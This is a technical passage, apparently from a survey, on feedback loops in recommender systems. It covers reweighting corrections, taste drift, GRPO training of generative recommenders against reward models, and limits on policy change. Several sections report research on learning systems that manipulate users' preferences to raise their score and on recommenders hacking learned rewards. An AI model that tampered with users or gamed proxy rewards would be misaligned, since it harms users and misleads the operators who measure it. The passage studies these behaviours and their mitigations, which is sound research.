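Krauth and colleagues also proposed a correction. It resembles inverse propensity scoring, but the probability now describes the recommender's choice instead of the user's attention. The basic weight on user $u$'s rating of item $i$ at step $s$ is

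$$\frac{1}{P(\text{recommend } i \text{ to } u \text{ at step } s\mid \hat\Theta_{s-1})}$$

where $\hat\Theta_{s-1}$ stands for the model's parameters after the previous training. Ratings of films that the model rarely recommended therefore count for more, and the weighted data resemble what random recommendations would have produced.

The basic weight requires every possible recommendation to have a positive probability at every step. Systems that never recommend the same film twice break this rule, so the method reuses the user's earlier rating of the film and assumes it would not have changed. Every item must still have had some chance of being recommended to each user at some step.

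In both simulations, the corrected model predicted ratings and ranked items better than the uncorrected one, though in most cases not as well as the model trained on random data. In a further test with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the mean squared error from 2.001 to 1.818, while the best earlier method reached 1.896. The recommender that generated the data for this test showed an unusually wide range of items. It gave each of the top 100 items ten times the chance of any other item, so almost half of its recommendations came from outside the top 100. A commercial ranker that nearly always shows its top-ranked items would produce much less data on other items for the correction to reweight.

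The correction would not help the kettle guide either, because its ten early displays without a click remain the only evidence about it, no matter how heavily the ranker weights them.

### Wider individual choice and more concentrated demand

A feedback loop can make each person's purchases more varied while making purchases across the whole market more concentrated. Suppose four people each buy only their own favourite product, and a shop then recommends coffee to all of them. If each person splits their purchases equally between coffee and their favourite, everyone buys two products instead of one, but half of all purchases go to coffee.

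Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern in simulations based on the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. For two simulated years, each shopper chose from a list of 20 recommended product categories with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently. The recommenders retrained every month. The study measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when they are concentrated on very few items.

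Between no adoption and full adoption of recommendations, individual shoppers' demand became less concentrated, with their average Gini coefficient falling by 11 to 35 percent depending on the recommender. But total demand became more concentrated under most recommenders. LightGCN, a graph-based model, more than doubled the overlap between shoppers. NeuMF, the most accurate model, reduced overlap by up to a third and left total demand about as concentrated at full adoption as with no recommendations. Concentration therefore depends on the choice of model as well as on retraining.

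*The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, a follow-up by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), added music-listening data from Last.fm and tracked each simulation month by month. People who relied more on recommendations often ended up with more evenly spread consumption than those who relied on them less, but at every fixed adoption rate, individuals' consumption became less even over time. On the Amazon data, one model raised the Gini coefficient of total demand from 0.71 to 0.95 as adoption went from zero to full. On Last.fm, the change in total demand was mild, and the top tracks gained plays mostly from people who already listened to them.

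The decline in variety over time is weak evidence against recommenders, because the purchases of simulated shoppers who ignored every recommendation also became less varied. Presumably this happened because the simulation drew 40 percent of their options from the items they already bought most.

The measure of individual diversity is also flawed, because Barlacchi and colleagues calculate it only over the items a person has bought. It therefore measures how evenly purchases are spread across those items, but not how many items there are. Someone who buys coffee ten times and tea ten times scores 0, the most diverse score possible, while someone who buys coffee ten times and ten other products once each scores 0.41, which counts as less diverse.

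### When recommendations change tastes

Chaney and colleagues kept tastes fixed so that only the data could change. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the recommendations change the user's interests as well. In their simulation, a user with interest $\mu$ in an item clicks it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. A click raises the interest by a small step $\delta$, and a display without a click lowers it by the same amount. The expected change per display is

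$$\delta\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-\mu}}-1\right)$$

With a step of 0.01, an interest of 1 grows by about 0.0046 per display, and an interest of −1 falls by the same amount. Repeated displays therefore strengthen both mild likes and mild dislikes. Jiang and colleagues call a system degenerate if interests eventually move arbitrarily far from their starting values, and they prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions when the system shows an item forever.

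One simulation had a single user, 100 items and five recommendations per step. Among the recommenders that favoured what the user liked, the one that knew the user's interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than two that had to learn them by exploring. Random recommendation was the slowest. Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed its recommendations to five items.

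The upper confidence bound algorithm, one of the exploring methods, adds a bonus to each item's observed click rate, with larger bonuses for items that have had fewer displays. It would have given the kettle guide more displays. If that guide still had ten displays and no clicks at step 1,000, its score would be about 1.47. The weaker guide, with 990 displays and a click rate of 10 percent, would score about 0.25.

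Exploration corrects for missing data more reliably than it counters changing tastes. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the recommender that knew the user's interests, degeneration sped up, because showing items at random uncovered some that strengthened interest even faster. Only larger amounts of noise slowed degeneration.

Adding items over time worked better when the system also explored, because it could then limit how often it showed any one item. Over 10,000 steps, growth from 100 to 600 items was enough to stop degeneration under random recommendation and the confidence-bound method. Thompson sampling, the other exploring method, needed growth to about 50,000 items. The recommenders with perfect knowledge degenerated regardless. If a news reader's interest attaches to a topic or a political party, new stories about it don't count as new items here, even though the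 site gets new stories every hour.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that liking reinforces itself without limit. Jiang and colleagues also analyse interests that return towards a fixed level, as they might if people tire of a topic. These interests stay bounded no matter how the system selects items.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different comparisons and different assumptions about users:

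| Study | Can recommendations change tastes? | Can users choose an item again? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | No | No | An ideal recommender |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The user's initial interests |
| Krauth and colleagues | No | No | The same model trained on random items |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | Only through past purchases and popularity | Yes | Lower adoption, or earlier months |

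Krauth and colleagues do not contradict Chaney and colleagues, because a system can be more homogeneous than the ideal and still less homogeneous than the same model trained on random data. The studies also measure different things, and overlap between users, concentration of demand and evenness within one person's purchases need not change together. For example, with NeuMF, full adoption made each shopper's purchases more even and reduced overlap between shoppers, but left total demand about as concentrated as with no adoption.

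There is much less field evidence on the effects of retraining a ranker on clicks it produced than on the effects of recommendations themselves. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on a retail site, in which recommendations increased individual diversity but reduced collective diversity. They also cite studies of Spotify in which recommendations narrowed what people listened to. Comparing users who get recommendations with users who don't doesn't show how much of the difference retraining causes. To find out, a company would have to run two copies of a ranker for months, each serving its own users, and retrain one on its full log and the other only on randomised displays.

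### Incentives to change the user

In Jiang and colleagues' model, users drift as a by-product of seeing things they like. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ask whether a learning algorithm will change users because doing so raises its score. Their example is a news recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

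Whether the algorithm learns to do this depends on how engineers train it. Krueger and colleagues devised a minimal test in which a model predicts two random numbers that average zero. Without manipulation, the best prediction is zero for both. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Doing so adds just over 0.25 to the squared error now and removes the other number's entire variance from the error later, so it lowers the total error if that variance is larger than 0.25.

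Models trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test, because this method reduces the error on the current step without rewarding changes that make later steps easier. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A model that happens to manipulate its environment has lower error, so it gets copied. The models trained this way often learned to manipulate, although the measure of success was the same.

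In a simulated news recommender, population-based training likewise produced earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests. Rotating the models among separate groups of users, so that no model could benefit from changes it had caused, worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. A company also selects on later results when it keeps whichever version of its ranker has the best numbers after several weeks. It could therefore favour a version that changes its audience, even if no single training run rewards that change.

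Reinforcement learning can reward such changes directly, because it trains a policy to maximise total reward over many steps. As an invented example, suppose a reader clicks 30 percent of gardening posts and 20 percent of political ones, but would click 50 percent of political ones after seeing five of them. Over 20 posts, showing only gardening brings six clicks on average, while showing only politics brings $5\times0.2+15\times0.5=8.5$. A ranker that maximises the next click shows gardening, but one that maximises the total shows politics and so changes what the reader clicks.

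In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh use causal diagrams to trace how a recommender can raise its later reward by changing the user's preferences, which they call user tampering. They then show that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, can learn such a strategy with simulated media users. They argue that remedies for similar tampering problems do not work for user tampering.

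Carroll and colleagues tried penalising the change, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They scored recommenders by three versions of the simulated users' preferences. These are the results when training and scoring both used the users' true preferences:

| Preferences used for scoring | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|
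| Those the users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without a penalty changed its users' preferences. It did well by their new preferences but would have been nearly worthless to them by their original ones. Adding the penalty reduced the reward that a company would normally measure by about 30 percent. Real companies can't see true preferences and would have to estimate them from behaviour. Estimation made the unpenalised recommender look better than it was, raising its score by users' original preferences from −0.08 to 1.28, but the estimates still favoured using the penalty.

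All of these users were simulated, and researchers programmed their preferences to respond to recommendations. Krueger and colleagues stress that the shifts in their news simulation happen "by construction". The experiments are good evidence that learning algorithms will exploit an audience they can change, but they don't measure how easily a feed changes real people. As more direct evidence of that, Krueger and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a fake news story later rated it as more accurate.

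### Preference change is not in itself harm

People's tastes are supposed to change, and a penalty based on their starting preferences would count even the new interests they gain from a good bookshop as damage. Random recommendations aren't a neutral standard either, since they would also change people. Krueger and colleagues make a related point with a collision alarm, which changes its own data by preventing crashes, and that change is desirable.

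They also distinguish between giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. They often favour the first, because it leaves room for people to change their minds when they hear good arguments. A ranker with an incentive to preserve preferences might keep showing a new parent the nightclub listings they used to read.

Drift in what people click is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm. An auditor can ask users whether they are glad to have a new interest, and check whether it brings the ranker extra clicks. A shift that users regret and that brings extra clicks is much more worrying than one users welcome, even if both look the same in the log.

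### Randomising, logging and retraining

None of these studies recommends a share of traffic to randomise. A rough calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose the current top item's click rate is well known, and the team wants to notice a rival that is better by $d$. If the rival's rate is $p$, it needs about

$$n\approx\frac{4p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

random displays for the difference to reach two standard errors. With $m$ rivals and $N$ displays in the period, the share to randomise is $mn/N$.

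For a rival at 11 percent against a top item at 10 percent, $n$ is about 3,900. With 20 rivals and a million displays, the share is almost 8 percent. If the team only cares about rivals at 15 percent or more, $n$ is about 200 and the share is 0.4 percent. Most teams should probably start from the larger difference, because missing a slightly better guide does little harm. They can also limit the randomisation to plausible candidates and to one place on the page. The same displays can be used to estimate position bias.

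A query that people type ten times a year can never produce enough displays by itself. For such queries, the ranker has to generalise from similar pages, and the random displays need to cover the kinds of pages it rarely shows.

For each display, the log should record the candidates, the item chosen, its position, the model version, whether the choice was random, and the probability that the policy would choose that item. Chaney and colleagues advise logging details of the deployed recommender because without them nobody can later separate its influence from people's tastes. Krauth and colleagues' correction needs the probabilities, which a team may be unable to reconstruct after overwriting the old model. The confidence-bound method always picks the item with the highest score, so its probabilities are all zero or one. A team that wants to use the correction should add some randomness.

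Part of the randomised log should stay out of training and serve as a test set. Chaney and colleagues warn that a test on ordinary logs favours recommenders similar to the one that produced those logs, so a new ranker that finds good but neglected pages may look worse than it is.

How often to retrain is the least studied of these choices. Chaney and colleagues found more homogenisation with repeated training than with training once, but a ranker that never retrains would miss new pages and new events. Barlacchi and colleagues retrained monthly throughout and left the effect of frequency for later work.

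The kettle example suggests that the amount of new evidence matters more than how often the model retrains. After ten displays, the better guide has a 31 percent chance of having no clicks, but after a hundred, the chance is about one in 100,000. A team could therefore wait to demote a new page until it has had a minimum number of displays, however often the rest of the model retrains. Training only on recent data also carries a risk. When a neglected page's few displays are too old to be included, the ranker loses its only evidence about the page. The page then stays hidden unless the ranker treats it as new and tries it again.

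## Training against a learned model of user feedback

The rankers described so far learn from what users did with items they saw. Some newer recommenders learn partly from predictions. Engineers train a reward model on past behaviour to predict how a user would respond to an item, then use its predictions as the reward for training the recommender. This extends training to items the user never saw, but the recommender can also raise its reward by recommending items that the reward model overrates.

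### Recommenders that generate items

A conventional system retrieves candidates and then ranks them, whereas a generative recommender reads the user's history and produces an item's identifier one token at a time, as a language model produces a sentence. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual kind of identifier, a short series of codes called a semantic ID. Similar items tend to share their first codes, so a descaling powder and a descaling liquid might differ only in the last one. Most combinations of codes match no item, so the software blocks any code that cannot lead to a real item.

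Engineers first train the model to imitate the log by predicting the item that each user chose next. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes items and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely.

It is hard to decide what reward each proposal deserves. The log may record one item that the user chose next, while the model proposes 16, most of which the user may never have seen. The simplest reward is 1 for the item that matches the log and 0 for everything else, so any other product the user would have loved gets the same reward as a useless one. A reward model can score each proposal separately, but there are no clicks to check its scores for unseen items, such as page D in the kettle example.

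### How group-based policy optimisation works

The usual training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each user history $x$, it follows these steps:

1. The recommender samples a group of $G$ candidate items.
2. A frozen reward model, meaning one that stays unchanged during training, gives each candidate $k$ a score $r_k$.
3. The algorithm converts each score into an advantage, which measures how far the candidate is above or below the group's average.
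4. It adjusts the recommender to make candidates with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The advantage is

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a user has just bought a kettle, and the reward model predicts click probabilities of 0.08 for descaling powder, 0.06 for a teapot, 0.04 for a mug and 0.02 for a phone case. The advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

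Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the update independent of how much the candidates really differ. Predictions of 0.0508, 0.0506, 0.0504 and 0.0502 would give exactly the same advantages as predictions spaced proportionally further apart, although differences that small are probably noise.

With the simple matching reward and 16 candidates, if only one candidate matches, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and the other 15 each get −0.26. If none match, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Reward models are appealing in large part because their scores nearly always differ between candidates.

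Let $\pi$ be the current policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the slightly older copy that produced the candidates. With $w_k=\pi(y_k\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k\mid x)$ for candidate $y_k$, GRPO maximises

$$\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G}\min\bigl(w_kA_k,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_k,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_k\bigr)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In practice the algorithm applies the first part to each token. Clipping means that a good candidate earns nothing more once its probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20 percent, within one update. The last term is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

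$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

is zero when the policy matches a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and grows as the two move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs.

GRPO can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. Zheng and colleagues show that its updates against below-average candidates can grow without limit, so that a few bad candidates dominate training. An engineer who sees recommendations get worse should check the reward to distinguish this failure from hacking. If the reward is still rising, hacking is the likelier explanation, and if it is falling too, the optimiser is probably unstable.

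### Rewards that rise while accuracy falls

Experiments on stored data usually hide the last item in each user's history and test whether the recommender can predict it. Hit rate, written HR@10 for a list of ten, is the share of users whose hidden item appears in the list. Since only one item counts as relevant, NDCG is $1/\log_2(i+1)$ if that item is in place $i$ and zero if it is missing. Both measures depend on user behaviour, unlike the expert-graded scores in earlier sections.

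*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards for a small language model trained with GRPO on Amazon reviews of industrial and scientific products. One was the score from SASRec, an older recommender that predicts a user's next item from their history. Researchers call this a collaborative reward because it draws on patterns across many users. Another measured how similar a candidate's text was to that of the item the user chose.

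The collaborative and text-similarity rewards kept rising during training even when accuracy was falling. The final NDCG@10 was 0.0414 with the collaborative reward and 0.0394 with the text-similarity reward, compared with 0.1220 with the simple matching reward. SASRec, which supplied the collaborative reward, scored 0.0806 when it made recommendations itself. The recommender trained on its scores did about half as well, so a poor reward model can't fully explain the low accuracy.

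Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, found the same pattern at the Chinese retailer JD.com with a reward that predicts clicks. The reward came from the company's production ranker, which scored a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one about 76 percent of the time (an AUC of about 0.76).

After training with plain GRPO, the average predicted click reward for the top ten items rose from 0.198 to 0.216, but HR@10 fell from 11.01 to 10.39 percent. The hallucination rate, which tracks invalid output, rose from 0.08 to 0.89 percent. Xu and colleagues report that HR@10 dropped sharply when they enlarged the training set, so they used only one week of logs.

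Adding ordinary supervised training on the items users chose raised the predicted click reward to 0.239, the highest of any version, and left HR@10 roughly where it started. In an A/B test, however, click-through changed by −0.09 percent relative to the production system, which was not statistically significant. The generated items may only have been candidates for a later ranking stage, which would dilute any effect. Even so, a team that looked only at predicted clicks would have expected a large improvement.

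### Exposure collapse

A recommender can lose variety before its hit rate falls noticeably. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with GRPO, using SASRec's scores as the reward, and counted how many different items it ranked first across all test users. On Amazon Beauty, which has 15,750 test users and 7,819 items, the count fell from 1,317 to 837, while HR@10 fell only from 0.0851 to 0.0843. They define exposure collapse as a fall of at least 30 percent in this count.

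The data are old review histories, so a hit means that the recommender predicted the next product someone reviewed. No user saw the recommendations or clicked on them. These are the results with semantic IDs, averaged over three training runs for each reward:

| Training reward | Beauty: different first items | Beauty: HR@10 | Sports: different first items | Sports: HR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 0.0851 | 840 | 0.0473 |
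| Random numbers | 1,313 | 0.0849 | 840 | 0.0476 |
| Matching the log, with a ranking penalty | 1,659 | 0.0876 | 788 | 0.0495 |
| SASRec score | 837 | 0.0843 | 169 | 0.0418 |
| SASRec score, tenfold KL penalty | 847 | 0.0843 | 192 | 0.0426 |
| SASRec score, popularity penalty | 1,377 | 0.0852 | 349 | 0.0447 |
| Each item's average SASRec score | 32 | 0.0318 | 15 | 0.0306 |
| SASRec score minus the item's average | 1,830 | 0.0813 | 699 | 0.0433 |
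| The same, scaled by its spread | 1,915 | 0.0818 | 1,652 | 0.0464 |

Random rewards had almost no effect, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't cause the collapse. SASRec doesn't make uniform recommendations either. When it ranked the Beauty catalogue directly, it put 3,407 different items first.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

$$r(u,i)=m(i)+\varepsilon(u,i)$$

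Here $m(i)$ is the average score of item $i$ over 4,000 sampled user histories, and $\varepsilon(u,i)$ is how much user $u$'s score for item $i$ differs from that average. Training on the average alone left 32 different first items, compared with 1,830 when training on the difference alone.

A plausible explanation is that an item with a high average score outscores the rest of its group for most users, so nearly every update makes the recommender more likely to generate it. The personal part of the score raises the item for some users and lowers it for others, and the recommender has to learn which users are which. GRPO also scores only the candidates that the recommender generates, so if the item that SASRec scores highest for a user is never among them, its high score has no effect.

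Whether the collapse on Beauty counts as reward hacking depends on the true objective. Having fewer different first items does not necessarily make recommendations worse, and the change in the overall hit rate was not statistically significant. But Li and colleagues found that the hit rate fell from 0.0346 to 0.0315 among users whose hidden item was of middling popularity. That is about 20 fewer hits, compared with about 13 fewer overall, so the other users must have gained a few. The case for reward hacking is clearer on Sports, where the overall hit rate fell significantly and the rate for the middling-popularity group dropped by more than half.

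With two other language models, the number of different first items fell by 23 and 41 percent while the overall hit rate rose. A team that checks only accuracy on held-out data could release either model without noticing the loss of variety.

### Subtracting each item's average

Li and colleagues' main remedy, per-item centring, subtracts each item's average reward from its reward for a given user, leaving only the personal part, $r(u,i)-m(i)$. Suppose the reward model gives a popular shampoo an average of 6 and a beard oil an average of 2. For someone who has just bought a razor, it gives the shampoo 5.5 and the beard oil 5. The original reward favours the shampoo, but the centred reward favours the beard oil, which gets 3 while the shampoo gets −0.5.

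GRPO subtracts the group's average, but this is the same number for every candidate, so the shampoo still scores highest. Standardising each user's scores across the catalogue has the same limitation. When Li and colleagues tested a version of this on Beauty, only 699 different items appeared in first place.

Centring removes an item's average, which contains real information. The person with the razor may in fact be more likely to buy the shampoo. On Beauty, centring reduced HR@10 from 0.0843 to 0.0813. The hit rate for users with hidden items of medium popularity rose to 0.0392, above its starting value, so the overall drop came from other users.

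Subtracting only half the average is a possible compromise. On Beauty this left 1,349 different first items and an HR@10 of 0.0850, both close to their values before reinforcement learning. With semantic IDs, none of the centred or scaled rewards beat the original model's hit rate on either dataset, whereas matching the log beat it on both. Centring looked more useful with single-token item identifiers, where it raised the original model's HR@10 from 0.0899 to 0.0904 on Beauty and from 0.0487 to 0.0506 on Sports.

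Li and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, but the penalty hardly helped, probably because it was too small to matter. In one of their gentler runs, the divergence reached 0.47. Even at the higher coefficient, that would produce a penalty of less than 0.005, while advantages are typically around 1. The test therefore provides little evidence about stronger penalties.

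### Rewarding matches with the log

The matching reward is harder to hack because it contains no predictions. During training, the recommender can raise it only by recovering more of the choices users actually made.

Tan and colleagues made this reward more informative by penalising wrong candidates more heavily when the recommender gave them a higher probability. If $\rho_k$ is a candidate's rank by probability, a wrong candidate's share of the total penalty is proportional to $1/\log(\rho_k+1)$. With four candidates and the correct one in third place, the rewards in rank order are −0.49, −0.31, 1 and −0.21. This change raised NDCG@10 from 0.1220 to 0.1256.

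The matching reward does not evaluate unseen items, so it avoids the reward model's errors but keeps the bias of a log that covers only what the previous system showed.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) take this approach further at JD.com in *OxygenREC-v2*. They argue that a ranking model scores unfamiliar output unreliably, and that engineers come to depend on such a model because the generator never learned to distinguish between kinds of behaviour. In a typical generative recommender, clicked items and ordered items come with the same instruction, so the model produces the same candidates whichever outcome the company wants.

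OxygenREC-v2 puts a token for a click, an add-to-cart or an order before the model's output. In pretraining, the token describes what the user did with the target item. When the system is live, the company chooses the token, for example using the order token on the shopping-cart page to get items the user is likely to order. Pretraining also drops items that users saw and ignored, and gives more weight to more valuable behaviours.

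Later training uses no external reward model. The system generates a group of candidates and gives each one partial credit for every code that matches the logged item, with more credit for earlier codes. If each code were worth half as much as the one before, a candidate with the first two of three codes right would get 0.86 of the full reward. The system then makes the best candidate in the group more likely. Unlike the simple matching reward, partial credit can reward an unseen item that resembles the one the user chose.

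The recommender also learns from a teacher, which is the same model given some of the user's later clicks, cart additions and orders. The teacher supplies probabilities for each code, and the method accounts for the teacher's certainty so that the recommender doesn't simply copy predictions that depend on those later actions.

In JD.com's offline tests, OxygenREC-v2 raised the hit rate for the top item from 4.62 to 5.64 percent over the pretrained baseline. It also beat a version trained with a proxy reward on six of seven measures. In A/B tests against the previous version, it raised the rate at which users clicked and bought by 1.6 to 4.4 percent and the value of sales by 2.8 to 6.8 percent. These tests compared complete systems, so they don't show how much of the gain came from dropping the reward model.

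### Using the reward model only where it seems reliable

Xu and colleagues keep the reward model but ignore it for most users. They first ranked the same 50 candidates twice, by the recommender's own probabilities and by the reward model's scores. The average position of the item the user chose was 15.79 in the first ranking and 15.31 in the second, so the reward model hardly helped. With 128 candidates, it made the average position slightly worse.

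In the 42 percent of cases where the recommender had put the chosen item outside its top third, the reward model improved the average position from 30.07 to 18.66. Part of this improvement comes from selecting cases where the recommender did badly, since even a random ordering would average about 25 on them. The reward model did better than that, so it contains useful information about hard cases, but less than the raw difference of 11 places suggests.

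Their method, AdaGRPO, always applies supervised training and adds the GRPO update only if a case passes two tests. With 50 candidates, the tests are:

1. The recommender ranks the item that the user chose below 16th place, so there is something to learn.
2. The reward model ranks that item in the top 16 and puts all five items borrowed from other users' candidates below 45th place.

Only 11.6 percent of cases passed similar tests in the preliminary analysis. At the end of training, AdaGRPO had an HR@10 of 11.63 percent, compared with 11.06 for the mixture that used the reward everywhere and 11.01 before training. Its hallucination rate was 0.27 percent, compared with 0.59 for the mixture. HR@10 had reached 12.18 percent earlier in training, so the tests did not fully prevent a later decline. A team using the method would still need to decide when to stop training, using data kept out of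 both training and the final evaluation.

These results are good evidence that using an unreliable reward less often does less damage, but weaker evidence that the remaining reward updates help. Xu and colleagues did not include a version that continued supervised training without the reward, and since AdaGRPO ignores the reward in most cases, the extra supervised training might account for much of the gain. The size of the gain is also uncertain. When they split the test cases into five equal groups by difficulty, AdaGRPO's average advantage over the mixture was only about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.57 in the main results.

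In a week-long A/B test, AdaGRPO raised product-page views by 0.43 percent, click-through by 0.27 percent and time spent by 0.23 percent, all statistically significant. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with the mixture's results, because the two tests ran at different times against different production systems.

The second test also requires the user's logged choice, so it can check only whether the reward model ranks that one item well. It leaves the model's scores for the other 50 candidates untested, even though the update changes the probabilities of all of them.

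### Replacing predictions with live feedback

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, used real user responses instead of predicted ones once its generative recommender was serving a quarter of its traffic. By then it could show users the recommender's own choices and record how they responded. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) says that user feedback reduces the risk of reward hacking because it directly reflects what users prefer.

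The reward is based on viewing time, which the system adjusts because people can watch a long video for longer than a short one. It does this in three steps:

1. It sorts the videos in the user's history into groups of similar length, with wider groups for longer videos.
2. It calculates what share of the videos in the relevant group the user watched for no longer than the new one. If someone watches a 45-second video for 40 seconds, and watched 17 of 20 similar videos for 40 seconds or less, the score is 0.85.
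3. It gives an advantage of 1 to the top quarter of scores in the training batch, −1 to any video the user explicitly disliked, and 0 to the rest.

An A/B test compared this reward with a reward model and with a combination of the two. The figures for Kuaishou's main app are changes relative to OneRec-V1, which already used a reward model but had a different architecture:

| Measure | Reward model | Live feedback | Both |
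|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
| Follows | +7.265% | +2.007% | +8.458% |
| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |

Live feedback increased time in the app by 0.03 percentage points more than the reward model did, but the reward model produced much larger gains in likes, follows and comments. The report gives no margins of error for these differences. It also doesn't compare the reward model's predictions with what users then did, so it doesn't show how much hacking there was to mitigate.

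The comparison changes both the source of the reward and what it measures. The reward model combined several objectives, while the live reward measured mostly viewing time, and the OneRec Team attributes the different results to this difference in objectives. To isolate the benefit of real feedback, Kuaishou would have to train one recommender on actual viewing scores and another on a model's predictions of the same scores.

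Still, live feedback clearly removes one source of error. Let $V$ be the value of a video to the user, $f$ the feedback they give and $\hat f$ the reward model's prediction of it, all on the same scale. The error in the predicted reward is then

$$\hat f-V=(\hat f-f)+(f-V)$$

Using real feedback removes the reward model's error, $\hat f-f$, but not the gap between watching and value, $f-V$. A video that keeps people watching by repeatedly delaying a promised reveal can earn the full reward, and measuring viewing time more accurately only makes that reward more reliable. Time in the app is a poor check on this gap because it is so closely related to the reward.

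The adjustment for length adds another weakness. The system compares each viewing time with the user's own history and counts the top quarter of every batch as good. If the whole feed gradually became worse, the standard would fall with it, and explicit dislikes would be the main remaining sign of a problem.

Feedback on another system's choices was less useful than feedback on the recommender's own. When the OneRec Team trained only on videos that the older recommendation pipeline had selected, time in the main app rose by 0.165 percent, but comments fell by 4.98 percent and video views by 0.90 percent. When they included videos that OneRec had selected, time in the app rose by 0.227 percent, comments by 6.39 percent and video views by 0.72 percent. This is likely because a recommender's mistakes show up in the feedback only if users see what it recommends.

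Kuaishou deployed OneRec-V2 with live feedback alone. In a one-week test, users spent 0.467 percent more time in the main app and 0.741 percent more in Kuaishou Lite than with OneRec-V1. Seven-day retention rose by only 0.069 and 0.034 percent, respectively. The OneRec Team acknowledge that their reward relies on a rule connecting short-term viewing to long-term value and does not optimise long-term value directly.

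A separate test used OneRec-V2 for all traffic from a small group of users. Likes rose by 15 percent on the main app and 13 percent on Kuaishou Lite, but views of cold-start videos, which have little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7 and 36.7 percent respectively. The new architecture may have contributed to this fall, and so may the feedback loop, because a new video that the recommender never shows cannot receive a reward.

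## Limiting how far a new ranking may move from the old one

A company can accept that its reward has faults and limit how far training may move the ranking from one it already trusts. If the old ranking is acceptable, a new one that stays close to it can't be much worse, even if the clicks are misleading.

### Why the set of allowed policies matters

Whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies the optimiser can choose. Suppose a ranker has three possible rankings for a query, with these invented scores:

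| Ranking | Clicks per search | DCG |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Z | 0.9 | 2.2 |

If the ranker has to pick one of the three and always show it, more clicks always mean a higher DCG, so clicks are an unhackable proxy. Clicks become hackable if the ranker may also choose at random. Tossing a coin between X and Z gives 0.7 clicks and a DCG of 1.6 on average, so moving from Y to the coin toss raises clicks and lowers DCG.

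Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning that the set includes every sufficiently small change to the probabilities of at least one policy. On these sets, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score.

Staying close to a good policy therefore does not make a proxy unhackable, though it does limit the damage from hacking. A ranker that shows Y 98 percent of the time, and X and Z 1 percent each, gets more clicks (0.602) but a lower DCG (1.992) than one that always shows Y. Its DCG is only 0.008 lower, whereas the coin toss lowers DCG by 0.4. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem also covers the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones.

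By contrast, if a finite set of policies contains at least two that behave differently, every true reward has some unhackable proxy on that set that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and clicks may not be one. It also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, with rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. A search ranker fits these assumptions if each query counts as a situation and each ranking as an action. A feed that changes its users' tastes fits them only if the description of the situation includes those tastes.

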